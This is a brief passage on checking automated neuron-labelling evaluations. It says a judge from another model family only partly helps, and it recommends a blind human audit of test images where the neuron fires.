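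Using a judge from a different model family only reduces the problem, because many of these models learned from similar pictures and captions on the web. A blind human audit of a few hundred test pictures is more convincing, provided it includes pictures on which the neuron fires and the model reports the concept. If the model's false annotations are concentrated in those pictures, the label's score is too high.
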